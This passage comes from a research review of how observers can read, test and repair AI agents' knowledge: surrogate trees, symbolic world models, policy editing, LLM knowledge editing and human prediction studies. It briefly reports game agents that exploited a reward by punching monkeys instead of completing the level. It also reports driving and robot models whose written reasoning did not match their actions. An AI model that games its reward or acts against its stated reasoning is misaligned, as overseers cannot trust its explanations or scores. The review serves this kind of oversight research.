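| Its own, with the stated action reversed | 91% | 18.8% |
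| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | 18.6% |

In these tests, the text DeepThinkVLA generated affected the robot's movements, but the robot did not follow what the text said. Reversing "grasp" and "release" changed the gripper commands slightly less often than gibberish did, and neither change moved the arm detectably closer to the target object or farther from it. The experiment was too small to rule out a difference in success of up to about ten percentage points.

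A larger test used a second model to steer DeepThinkVLA's text toward correct statements. The share of correct claims about whether the robot was holding an object rose from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the robot's success rate went from 78.9% to 78.3%. The outcome changed in 145 of 1,509 episodes, with 68 failures becoming successes and 77 successes becoming failures. The average success rate doesn't show these changes, and Zhao and colleagues' success rates could miss similar ones.

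Steering had a more useful effect on Alpamayo 1.5. On 300 difficult driving clips, statements about braking rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total reduction in speed that followed them rose from 8.4 to 24.0 meters per second. Collisions fell from 15.3% to 10.7% of clips. In another test, the car approached a yellow left-turn arrow, but its text mentioned only the green light for traffic going straight. When Karnik and colleagues replaced this text with one about the arrow, the car's planned path slowed toward a stop.

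How much a robot depends on its written reasoning may also vary with the situation. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tested DeepThinkVLA on tasks in which only language determines the goal. The robot received a corrupted instruction, together with the reasoning it would have written if the instruction had been correct. This restored 47.8 percentage points of the success rate lost to the corruption. The result may differ from Karnik and colleagues' because their robot still had a correct instruction and could often manage without the reasoning. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) likewise found that written reasoning strongly influences decisions when the model generates its actions from that reasoning.

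Even for Alpamayo 1.5, an observer can't assume that a particular statement will match the car's next move. Foutter and colleagues edited images of 66 driving scenes to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists. They then used Google's Gemini, a language model, to judge whether each driving model's text and planned path were proper responses.

| Driving model | Text responded | Path responded | Both responded, and for the same reason |
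|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to keep text and path consistent | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's written plan was to yield to a cyclist, but it then planned to steer without slowing down. The specially trained model did better, but its path often responded to a hazard when its text did not. None of the models were trained on AI-generated images, so these low scores are not a good estimate of their performance on real roads.

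### Readable copies of opaque agents

If an agent has no readable knowledge, an observer can fit a surrogate, such as a decision tree, and read that instead. The causal test doesn't work on the surrogate, because the agent never uses it, so changing a branch of the tree doesn't change what the agent does. The observer has to rely on how closely the two match, usually measured by fidelity, the share of situations in which they choose the same action.

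A surrogate with 95% fidelity is unlikely to match the agent over a long run, because small disagreement rates compound. If disagreements occur independently, the chance that it matches the agent for 100 steps is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. At 99% fidelity the chance is about 37%. For an even chance, the surrogate needs a fidelity of about 99.3%.

A surrogate's disagreements with the agent are often not independent. Suppose the household robot takes 18 steps to reach the cabinet, one to open it and one to put the cup inside. A surrogate with no rule for opening doors could agree with the robot in 19 of these 20 situations (95%). If its errors were independent, it would have a 36% chance of matching the robot through the whole task, but it never does. An observer who read the surrogate would wrongly conclude that the robot tries to put the cup away without opening the cabinet. Disagreeing about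 the route to the cabinet is harmless, but each such disagreement lowers fidelity just as much.

A separate score for each action would reveal the missing rule. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) learn logic rules from an agent's behavior and calculate an "activation rate", which measures how well the rules for an action match what the agent does. In the cabinet example, the surrogate's score for "open" would be zero. But people choose the terms the rules can contain, so the rules may leave out a feature the agent relies on because nobody thought to include it.

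Researchers can also let the surrogate act in the agent's place and measure how well it performs. In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on standard control tasks and fitted decision trees to the networks. They also introduced SYMPOL, a method that trains a tree directly from rewards. Each branch in a SYMPOL tree compares one input with a threshold. This yes-or-no choice is too abrupt for the usual training methods, so the algorithm treats it as gradual when working out how to adjust the tree. It uses the abrupt version whenever the tree acts, which means the tree that people read is the one that chooses the actions.

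The table shows average rewards, where higher is better.

| Task | Network | Fitted tree, 5 levels | Fitted tree, 8 levels | SYMPOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Swing up a two-part arm | −72 | −97 | −75 | −80 |
| Drive a car up a hill | 95 | 97 | 96 | 94 |
| Swing up a pendulum | −191 | −1,251 | −854 | −323 |
| Land a spacecraft | 241 | −197 | −150 | −57 |

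The fitted trees did about as well as the networks on the hill task but far worse on the pendulum and spacecraft tasks. A tree that can't land the spacecraft clearly leaves out something important about a network that can. Deeper trees usually lost less performance but are harder to read. The eight-level trees averaged 292 nodes, compared with about 50 for SYMPOL's trees. Another method, VIPER, produces trees with 1,000 nodes, which are more useful for mathematical proofs than for reading.

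Rewards are only indirect evidence of fidelity, because a surrogate could earn the same reward as the agent while acting differently, or lose most of the reward through a few wrong actions. SYMPOL avoids this problem because there is no separate agent to match, but it performed far worse than the network on the spacecraft task, scoring −57 against 241. A developer who needs the better landing still has to use the network.

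Marton and colleagues also describe a mistake they found by reading a SYMPOL tree. The agent had learned to cross a small grid with lava in it, where the goal was always in the top right corner. It solved the task consistently, but its tree contained nothing about finding the goal, only rules for following the wall and avoiding lava. When they moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, and so did agents controlled by neural networks. After they retrained the SYMPOL agent with the goal and lava in random places, its new tree included a check for the goal, and it could solve the changed grids.

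An observer might have found the same mistake in a fitted tree, since the fitted trees earned as much reward as the network on the original grid. But the observer would still have had to move the goal and run the network to check whether the network made it too.

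## Testing stored knowledge against the world and repairing it

An agent can follow its stored knowledge exactly and still fail because the knowledge is false. If the agent has an explicit world model, an observer can test it in four steps:

1. Save a state of the real environment, such as the household robot standing at the shut cabinet with the cup, and describe the same state in the model's terms.
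2. Choose a sequence of actions, including some the agent would not normally take.
3. Carry out the actions in the environment, and use the model to predict their results from the same starting state.
4. Compare the predicted changes with the real ones.

The unusual actions matter because an agent's normal behavior can hide mistakes in its model. Suppose the robot's world model predicts that "put the cup in the cabinet" always leaves the cup inside. This prediction has come true in every recorded run because Rule 2 makes the robot open the door first. If the observer tries "put" with the cabinet shut, the model still predicts that the cup ends up inside, but in the environment it stays in the robot's gripper. The model is missing the condition that the door must be open, and replaying old recordings would not have revealed this.

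Step 4 should count only things that change. Most of a scene stays the same from one moment to the next, so a model that always predicted "no change" would otherwise score well. Like ADAM's experiments, the test also needs an environment that can restart from a chosen state.

### High scores with an unreliable world model

Shindo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes*, built this test into the training of an agent that plays Atari-style video games. They call the agent an Explicit Symbolic Behavioral Model (ESBM). It has these parts:

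- Predicates turn what is on the screen into facts. In the submarine game Seaquest, for example, a predicate could report that oxygen is low whenever the gauge falls below a threshold.
- Weighted rules link facts to actions. The program adds up the weights of the rules that favor each action and takes the action with the highest total. Two rules for "up" with weights of 2 and 1 would outvote a rule for "fire" with a weight of 2.5.
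- Options are short procedures with a maximum number of steps, such as a route to a stranded diver.
- The mechanism memory is the world model. Each entry describes a situation and an action, and predicts the resulting events, movements, and changes in score and lives.

After each round of play, one component writes questions and branching tests aimed at the agent's recent failures, and a language model proposes small edits. The system normally accepts an edit if it improves the game score, the answers or the predictions without making any of the others much worse.

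The question test covers topics such as hazards, routes, and what would happen if the agent acted differently. A separate answerer sees the question, selected parts of the ESBM, and excerpts from recorded play. An answer counts only if it is correct and the answerer can identify the entry or recording that supports it. The final tests had 138 questions for Kangaroo, 194 for Seaquest, and 310 for King Kong.

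| Test | Kangaroo | Seaquest | King Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Questions about what would happen otherwise | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Predictions after branching | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Same predictions by a decision tree | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.14 |

The ESBM predicted far better than a decision tree trained on the same amount of data, but it was still often wrong. In King Kong it scored 0.95 on questions about alternative actions but only 0.38 on the branching test, where the researchers tried such actions in the game and checked its predictions against the results. One likely reason for the gap is that a question can be quite general, such as whether the player loses a life by touching a bomb, while the branching test requires specific predictions. The answer key may also have raised the score on the questions, because Shindo and colleagues allow an answer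 in the key to rest on one of the ESBM's own accepted mechanism entries, so a response can be marked correct for matching what the ESBM already contains.

Despite these errors, the ESBM outscored the other agents that played under the same conditions. PPO is a common method for training neural networks from rewards, and EvoSymbol is a symbolic agent similar to the ESBM, but its training uses only the game score.

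| Agent | Kangaroo | Seaquest | King Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 3,800 | 524 | 1,250 |
| EvoSymbol | 96,800 | 8,442 | 1,426 |
| ESBM | 104,010 | 11,716 | 2,726 |

An ESBM can play well with a poor world model because its rules choose the actions. A mechanism entry affects those actions only if a predicate refers to it, so a false entry may never lower the agent's score. An observer who read the mechanism memory to learn how King Kong works would often be misled, and could not detect the errors from the high score. EvoSymbol's results also show that an agent can score well without any of these tests, although the ESBM's average was higher in every game.

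An agent can also understand its environment and still fail at its task. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of world models for language-model agents, describes a benchmark that scores success and understanding separately. As tasks became harder, agents' success fell sharply, while their scores on questions about the environment stayed fairly stable.

Shindo and colleagues then changed one rule in each game and let the agents keep learning for 20,000 frames. The table shows each agent's score as a share of what it earned in the original game.

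| Change | PPO, before and after learning | ESBM, before and after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo: faster monkeys | 54% → 66% | 71% → 94% |
| Seaquest: oxygen runs out faster | 46% → 60% | 65% → 90% |
| King Kong: faster bombs | 38% → 53% | 61% → 86% |

The ESBM lost less at first and recovered more. But 20,000 frames is very little for PPO, which usually trains on millions, and the ESBM also had a language model proposing its edits. The experiment can't show whether the tested world model made the difference, because it doesn't include EvoSymbol, which has editable rules but no tested world model.

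The question scores also don't measure how much more transparent the ESBM is than an opaque agent. Shindo and colleagues reasonably didn't give PPO the question test, because it has no symbolic store for the answerer to read and a score of zero would only have restated that. A direct comparison would let observers use the best tools available for each agent, such as probes for the neural network, and grade both sets of answers against what happens in the game.

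### World models written as code

A world model can also be an ordinary computer program. *One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduced OneLife, which learns such a program for a survival game called Crafter. A language model explores the game until its character dies or time runs out, then writes small "laws" in Python to explain what changed. Each law has a condition and an effect, such as how a zombie moves when the player is near. OneLife then gives more weight to laws that better predict the recorded play.

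Random play rarely reaches events such as crafting an iron sword, so Khan and colleagues scripted scenarios that cover all the game's main mechanics. They measured how highly the model ranks the true next state against at least six altered versions that break the rules, for instance by letting the player craft an item without the materials. They also counted the corrections needed to turn the model's predicted state into the real one.

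| World model | True state ranked first | Corrections needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.5% | 121.5 |
| WorldCoder, which assumes no chance events | 0% | 27.2 |
| OneLife's laws, weighted by an earlier method | 10.8% | 10.6 |
| OneLife's laws, without learned weights | 13.0% | 8.5 |
| OneLife | 18.7% | 8.8 |

The two measures can give conflicting results. WorldCoder's predictions needed far fewer corrections than random ones, but WorldCoder never ranked the true state first. It is easy to predict most of a scene correctly when most of it stays the same. Li and colleagues describe a similar problem with shopping agents, where a predicted web page can closely resemble the real one but lack the product the agent is looking for.

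Even OneLife ranked the true state first less than a fifth of the time. It still picked the better of two plans in all three scenarios that Khan and colleagues tried. In one, the better plan was to make a sword before fighting zombies instead of attacking at once. This is weak evidence, since guessing would get all three right one time in eight, but it suggests that a model with many errors may be good enough for choosing between very different plans.

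OneLife can compare its laws with recorded play, but a language model that writes a world model from a description alone has no recordings to check it against. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on this task, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*. Each model had to specify the players, the possible states and actions, the probability of each result, and what each player could observe.

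The researchers had human-written reference models for nine simple games. They first checked whether each generated model ran and was consistent, for example whether its probabilities added up to 1. Then they matched its names to those in the reference and compared the two structures for the first three moves. Of 135 generated models, 134 passed the first check, but only 28 matched the reference exactly.

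In the games, the language models mostly invented details. All 27 of Claude Opus 5's game models ran, but only one matched the game it described. For a game with two possible bids, Claude Opus 5 wrote a model with four, although the instructions ruled out invented amounts. The resulting model had 101 states, and a planner using it would be solving a different game.

Omissions were more common in 11 open-ended situations, such as deciding how to share scarce resources. In a balanced subset of nine, 104 of 135 generated models passed the first check. Four of the five language models included 21% to 38% of the expected features on average, though most of what they included matched the reference. Claude Opus 5 again added more, covering 72% of the expected features, but less than half of its content matched the reference.

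Some of these mismatches are probably not mistakes. Two people could reasonably divide the same situation into different states, and the comparison penalizes that. Agreement also varied more between games than between language models, which suggests that some descriptions allow several good models of the game. The language models worked with reasoning turned off, so they might do better with it on. But the invented bids are clear errors, and repeated attempts were inconsistent. All three attempts matched the reference in only 4 of 45 combinations of game and language model.

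A simpler check would have missed nearly all of this, since an automated checklist of required content and forbidden assumptions passed all 135 game models. Djaffal and colleagues had planned to have people label what each open-ended situation must include, but had not yet done so. These situations have no simulator to branch, so an observer needs that kind of human judgment.

### A Pong player that followed the wrong paddle

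When a test reveals a false or unreliable belief, someone has to find its source and correct it. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) did this in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* for Pong, a video game in which two players hit a ball back and forth with paddles.

Delfosse and colleagues' agents, called SCoBots, choose an action in three stages. The first lists the objects on the screen and their positions. The second computes relations between them, such as the distance between the ball and a paddle. The third, a decision tree, picks an action from these relations. To build the tree, they first train a small neural network for the third stage and then fit the tree to it.

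The tree's path for one moment in Pong showed that the agent was choosing its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignoring the ball. This works because the computer opponent follows the ball with a slight delay, so the height of its paddle is more than 99% correlated with the ball's. The paddle's position may even be more reliable than the ball's, since the ball flickers on the screen.

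To check this reading, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. The SCoBots' scores fell to the level of random play, and so did those of ordinary neural networks trained on the same game. Nobody had noticed the problem in those networks. Researchers had inspected them with importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most affect an action. The maps highlighted both paddles and the ball, which showed that the networks used the opponent's paddle but not how they used it.

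The repair was to remove the opponent from the list of objects and train again. The new agent played well both in ordinary Pong and with the opponent hidden. Reading the tree had raised the suspicion, and the altered game confirmed it. An observer could have run the same test on a neural network, but would first have needed a reason to hide the opponent.

Some bad behavior comes from the rewards rather than from a false belief. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top and rescue a baby kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Delfosse and colleagues' unguided agents scored well without completing the level. The researchers fixed this by adding a reward for getting closer to the baby. A high Kangaroo score, including the ESBM's, is therefore not evidence that an agent has learned to rescue the baby.

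### Changing a policy by hand

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, present INTERPRETER, which fits a small decision tree to a trained neural network and converts the tree into a Python program of if-else statements. The program then plays in the network's place. By editing a few words of the program, they corrected the same fault that Delfosse and colleagues had to retrain their Pong agent to fix.

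The Pong program used the opponent's vertical position in one of its six conditions. Kohler and colleagues replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y`. The edited program played ordinary Pong as well as before, and it no longer did worse in a version where the opponent stands still after returning the ball.

In Seaquest, players are supposed to rescue divers, but the game gives no points for bringing them to the surface. The original program saved at least one diver in 18.6% of games. Kohler and colleagues added one line at the top:

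```
if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"
```

The edited program saved at least one diver in 98.5% of games. A reader can also see possible side effects from the line's position. Whenever its condition holds, the submarine goes up, regardless of what the rest of the program would have done about nearby enemies. The 98.5% measures only the behavior the line was meant to change, so someone still has to check whether the submarine now crashes more often.

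In Tennis, no program with up to 64 nodes played as well as the network. Kohler and colleagues fitted one 32-node program for each side of the net and added a condition that switches between them. The combination did better than a single program of 32 or 64 nodes.

These edits depend on the program having the right terms. If the list of objects leaves out the oxygen gauge, nobody can write a rule about oxygen. Correcting the program also leaves the original neural network unchanged, as with any surrogate.

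A readable entry can also be the wrong place to make a repair. For example, correcting one of Kintsugi's operators would not have changed its results in the ALFWorld games. Rerunning the failed tasks after each edit, as Kintsugi does, would show that the correction had no effect.

### Editing facts in neural network weights

Researchers have also developed ways to change single facts in a language model without retraining all of it. Some methods find the weights that contribute most to an answer and adjust them. Others train a separate system to translate a requested edit into changes to the weights. The success rates of these methods are not directly comparable with those of Kohler and colleagues, who changed game strategies rather than facts. In both cases, an observer has to check whether the edit worked and what else it changed.

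The usual test of an edit checks whether the model gives the new answer to the edited question, gives it again when someone rephrases the question, and keeps its old answers to unrelated questions. In *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined whether a model that passes this test has really adopted the new fact. They made 1,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, with each of three recent methods: AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit.

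Many earlier studies had used a lenient version of the test, which gives the model the correct beginning of the answer before it writes each next piece. Gu and colleagues also had the model write the whole answer by itself. They then added a multiple-choice test that shows the model the old and new answers together, and the model chooses between them from memory.

| Method | New answer, with help | New answer, without help | New answer chosen over old |
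|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 45.7% | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 37.3% |

The editing method RLEdit looks almost as good as AlphaEdit until the edited model has to choose between its old answer and the new one. In one example, an edited model wrote that Superman belongs to the "DC Universe", but picked its old answer, "New Gods", when given both options. Gu and colleagues call this surface compliance. When they added "uncertain" as a third option, the models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit picked it much more often than the unedited model did.

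The multiple-choice test shows that an edit can hold for one type of question and fail for another, so an observer should test an edit in several forms. The test can't prove what the weights contain, because it too measures only behavior. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the RippleEdits benchmark, which checks both the edit and what follows from it. For example, after an edit that gives a company a new chief executive, the model should name the same person when the question uses the company's nickname. It should also give the new chief executive's birthplace, and its answer about the headquarters' location should not change.

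A knowledge base can handle some of these consequences automatically. If a program looks up the chief executive and then that person's birthplace, one corrected entry changes both answers. This works only for consequences that the program derives from the entry, not for copies of the old fact stored elsewhere.

Edits to weights can also damage unrelated abilities. AlphaEdit was the most successful method in Gu and colleagues' multiple-choice test, but scores on general benchmarks fell steadily as it made more edits. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026) also found that AlphaEdit lowered a model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026), every method declined over a long enough series of edits. In one test, ROME, an older method, reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's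 score from 56.7 to 23.4 on questions the edits should not have affected.

Newer methods do less damage. *FisherEdit* (2026) reports stable results on six general tests, including coding and science questions. Its measure of how poorly the model predicts ordinary text rose only from 10.8 after 200 edits to 11.1 after 1,000. But such tests only sample a model's abilities. An observer can see every changed line by comparing two versions of a rule file, but can't tell from a list of changed weights which other answers will change.

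Even a successful edit may fail when the model reads something that contradicts it. When the prompt included a passage supporting the old answer, the model edited with AlphaEdit chose the new answer only 5.9% of the time, down from 79.4%. This is not necessarily a fault, because users often want a model to follow a passage in the prompt. But if an agent retrieves notes, one outdated note could make it return to the old answer.

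Edits to weights are also hard to reverse. Gu and colleagues edited the same 1,000 facts three times, first to the correct answers, then to false ones, then back to the correct ones. With AlphaEdit, the model chose the correct answer 79.4% of the time after the first round but 56.8% after the third. Accuracy fell from 41.9% to 27.8% with RLEdit and from 37.3% to 34.2% with UltraEdit. If someone changes rule 2 of the household robot and then changes it back, the file is identical to the original and the robot behaves as it did before. To be sure of the same result with a neural network, its developers would have to restore a saved copy of all the old weights, which would also remove every other edit made since.

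## Predicting the agent's next action: experiments with people

Someone who has read or just repaired an agent's rules usually wants to know what the agent will do next. Whether an explicit agent makes this easier to predict depends on the reader, so researchers have to test it with people. An experimenter could show one group the household robot's four lines and another group the fifteen-number network, tell both that the robot is standing at the shut cabinet with the cup, and ask for its next action. The first group only has to check two conditions, while the second has to work through about ten multiplications and ten additions, then compare three scores.

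A fair version of this experiment needs:

- The same task for both agents, because some tasks are easier to predict than others.
- Agents of similar skill. A car that never changes lanes is easy to predict but not much use.
- A comparison, either between groups or between descriptions that the same people use in random order. Most people would guess that a robot opens a shut cabinet before putting a cup in it, so a high score alone doesn't show that the rules helped.
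- Measured predictions as well as opinions, since people can feel that they understand an agent and still be wrong about it.

Few experiments meet all four conditions.

### Working out an action by hand

Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, gave 15 people three policies for cart-pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The policies were a decision tree, a small neural network, and a decision list, which works like the household robot's rules. For each policy, participants looked at five situations and worked out what the agent would do. Silva and colleagues timed them and asked them to rate statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" on a seven-point scale.

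Participants finished faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and gave both higher ratings. If the three descriptions were equally easy, chance would produce differences this large less than once in 10,000 experiments. But Silva and colleagues report only times and ratings, not how many predictions were correct, so they can't rule out that people worked faster with the tree because they were less careful.

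Silva and colleagues also gave participants a simplified version of the trained network, with weights changed to make the arithmetic less frustrating, and they report no cart-pole score for that version. The original network scored 500, the tree 499.5 and the list 414. The simplification probably helped the network in the comparison, since participants consistently reported, when they saw the original afterward, that they would have given up on it. Even the original was tiny by modern standards, with no hidden layer (no intermediate values like u and v).

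Paleja, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured accuracy in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control*. Their agents drive a simulated car and must set exact amounts of acceleration and steering. An ordinary decision tree does this badly because each branch ends in one fixed action, so each branch of their tree ends in a short formula. In a version that lands a spacecraft, for example, one branch applies when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the angular velocity is above 0. The main engine's setting is then 0.2 plus 2.1 times the craft's angle, so an angle of 0.1 gives 0.41.

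In the experiment, 34 people calculated the car's outputs from a tree, from a written version of the tree, and from a neural network. Each person gave six answers per description, two for each of three situations. They got more answers right with the tree than with the network, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. They were also faster with the tree and the text than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable. Paleja and colleagues published the scores as charts without exact figures, so the size of the advantage is unclear.

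The agents in this study could have similar skill. The table compares the best tree with three networks on a simulated stretch of the I-94 highway in Michigan.

| Agent | Numbers in the policy | Average reward | Unsafe lane changes in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with four leaves | 49 | 911 | 0 |
| Small network | 46 | 907 | 13 |
| Medium network | 862 | 901 | 0 |
| Large network | 71,426 | 897 | 3 |

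Paleja and colleagues don't specify which network the participants saw, but nobody could work through 71,426 numbers by hand. If the participants saw the smallest network, the tree's advantage came from its form, not its size, because the tree and that network contain almost equally many numbers.

A picture of the traffic didn't make any of the descriptions significantly easier to use. Practice didn't help either. People were fastest and most accurate on their first attempt, perhaps because they got tired later or because the first situation had fewer cars. The results were similar on a second simulated road, but each participant worked with only one of the roads, so each comparison included fewer than 34 people.

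### Predicting a teammate during a game

People in these experiments could take as long as they needed, but someone working alongside a robot has to predict its actions while it moves. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) tested this in Minecraft with an agent that gathers and crafts materials while a person builds a house. The agent uses two decision trees with four leaves each. One infers what the person is doing, and the other uses that inference to choose the agent's action.

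In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play with each of three displays: no explanation, a short phrase giving the trees' current outputs, and the trees themselves with the active branches highlighted. Every two minutes, the game stopped for multiple-choice questions about the current state of the game and how the agent made decisions. People also answered questions about what the agent would do next, what it would do if the situation were different, and what would lead it to take a helpful action.

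Neither explanation improved answers about the current state, which people could already see on the screen. Both improved answers about how the agent made decisions. Only the trees significantly improved answers about future actions compared with no explanation.

This is good evidence that seeing a small tree helps people predict an agent as it acts, because Paleja and colleagues measured predictions and kept the task and the agent's skill identical in all three conditions. But they compared a visible tree with a hidden one, and did not test a neural network agent, for which developers could have displayed something else. They also designed the trees by hand, and *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026) objects that this leaves it unclear whether the findings apply to agents that learn.

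In the second experiment, 30 people built the house with the agent as fast as they could. Paleja and colleagues divided them into 17 experts and 13 novices, based on how quickly they had built the same house alone. The novices finished sooner with the short phrase than with no explanation, but they did not finish sooner with the trees. The experts took longer when they had an explanation, and longer still when the display included both trees instead of only the one that chose the agent's actions.

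These groups are small, and Paleja and colleagues separated experts from novices after looking at the data, so the difference between the groups needs another test. Their suggested explanation is plausible, though. Reading a tree takes attention, and an expert who already has a good idea of what a helpful teammate will do gains little from it. The display therefore helped spectators predict the agent but was of little use to the people who had to work with it.

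Team performance is also an indirect measure of prediction, because an agent can raise it without becoming easier to predict. In the cooking game Overcooked-AI, a computer can raise the score by acting faster than any person could. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) describes a version in which the person and the agent move simultaneously, so that the score depends more on how well they cooperate. The agent in that version learns a tree that players can read and change.

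### Predicting from readable copies

Two studies from 2026 tested people on readable models that researchers had fitted to neural networks. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fitted a decision tree to a network that plays Ms. Pac-Man, a maze game in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. Fifty people used the tree to work out its action in four situations, then rated how much they trusted it. Nobody worked from a network or another description for comparison, so the experiment can't show that the tree made prediction easier.

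The experiment also has problems that a comparison group would not solve. The tree's conditions, such as "feature 13 is at most 0.81", refer to 16 numbered features that a neural network extracts from the screen. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that these features have no explicit meaning. A person could answer every question correctly by comparing numbers and still be unable to predict Ms. Pac-Man's next move while watching the game.

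The published questions don't match the published tree either. The tree starts by testing feature 13, but the questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12. Most of those values are in the thousands, whereas the paper's worked example for the tree uses values below 12. The published tree is also shortened to three levels, while Qian and colleagues measured game performance with the full tree. Someone who predicted the published tree's actions perfectly could still be wrong about the actions of the full tree and of the network it imitates.

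*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) fits causal graphs to recordings of a neural network playing MicroRTS, a simple strategy game. The variables are mostly counts of units, such as the number of blue barracks. A global graph summarizes all the recorded games, and a local graph shows how strongly the variables affect one another at a particular moment.

Eight people with long experience of strategy games answered multiple-choice questions about what would happen next. They got 8 out of 8 right with the local graphs and 4 out of 8 right with SHAP values, which estimate how much each input contributed to the agent's choice. With SHAP values, they could also look back at earlier moments in the game. Everyone used both tools, with different questions for each.

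These totals suggest that each person answered one question per tool. If so, four people were right only with the graph and nobody was right only without it. If the tools were equally good, all four results would favor the graph by chance one time in 16. Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory, which is fair given so few answers. Their questions may also have suited the graphs. One was which type of friendly unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units, and the graphs have arrows for this sort of effect.

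Participants rated the graphs favorably on a five-point scale. The global graph averaged 4.5 for helping them understand the agents and 3.75 for containing enough information, while the local graphs averaged 4.63 and 4.38. However, one participant was confused by a pair of arrows showing that heavy units reduced ranged units and ranged units reduced heavy ones. After help from the experimenter, the participant accepted this as a trade-off in what the agent could build. In a separate check on a global graph, Zhang and colleagues raised their threshold for including an arrow from 95% to 99%, and both of these arrows disappeared. The participant may therefore have been right to hesitate. The ratings don't show whether the other participants would have noticed that some arrows had weaker support.

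### Measurements that replace human readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers look for measurements that a computer can make instead. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, applied two of them to about 40,000 policies:

- The time a computer needs to choose one action stands in for the effort of working out that action by hand.
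- The size of the policy in bytes stands in for the effort of reading all of it.

A decision tree can contain far more tests than a reader needs to predict one action, because each decision follows only one path. A balanced tree with 64 leaves contains 63 tests, but a reader needs only six of them to find an action.

Kohler and colleagues first rewrote every policy as a plain Python program that performs one operation at a time. Without this step, measurements for policies of the same type were almost the same even when the policies had very different numbers of parameters, because the software that ran them hid the extra work.

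Trees ran faster than networks, but networks were sometimes smaller when the two had similar numbers of parameters. The policy with the best balance between reward and simplicity was a network in a spacecraft-landing task and a tree in Pong. None of the simplified policies could solve Seaquest, where the agent receives 180 input values.

Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, use a simpler measure, the number of leaves in a tree. They fit trees with up to 1,024 leaves to neural networks and then cut branches away. Their most successful method works like this:

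1. Run the tree and count how often the agent visits each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least-visited nodes, and merge neighboring leaves that give the same action.
3. Run the smaller tree and measure its reward. If the reward is too low, undo the cut, split the batch in half and try each half separately.
4. Repeat until no more nodes can go.

The lowest acceptable reward changes as the tree shrinks:

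```
required reward = min(max(previous reward − Δ, Φ), R − Δ)
```

R is the reward of the unpruned tree, Δ is the largest drop allowed in one step, and Φ is the lowest reward allowed at any point. Suppose R is 500, Δ is 10 and Φ is 450. The first cut must leave a reward of at least 490. If it leaves exactly 490, the next cut may lower it to 480, and so on down to 450. The last term keeps the requirement from rising above 490 if a cut improves the reward.

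The table shows some of the trees this produced for a spacecraft-landing task in which the original network scored 262.

| Leaves | Average reward | Share of the network's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 90% |
| 126 | 163.5 | 62% |
| 32 | 206.4 | 78% |
| 29 | 185.3 | 70% |

The tree with 32 leaves did better than the one with 126, so a smaller tree doesn't always perform worse. Some of this difference is probably noise, since the standard deviations ranged from about 90 to 150 points. On harder tasks, much of the loss came before any pruning. In a walking task, even the unpruned tree earned less than half the network's reward.

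Checking the reward matters because a rarely used branch can be essential, as rule 2 is for the household robot. But the check can't reveal the need for a branch that handles a situation missing from the test runs, such as a child standing in front of the cabinet. Removing that branch to make the tree easier to read would make the robot less safe.

These measurements can substitute for human readers only if people find the policies that score well easier to predict. Kohler and colleagues tested no new readers, but they compared their results with earlier user studies, in which people found decision trees easier to understand than models based on equations. The running times agree with those studies, but the sizes don't always. Kohler and colleagues treat the disagreement as support for Lipton's argument that a compact network can be easier to understand than a very deep tree. If they would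 have accepted either agreement or disagreement as confirmation, neither is strong evidence. They also found that networks with worse scores take longer to verify, but this only relates one computer measurement to another.

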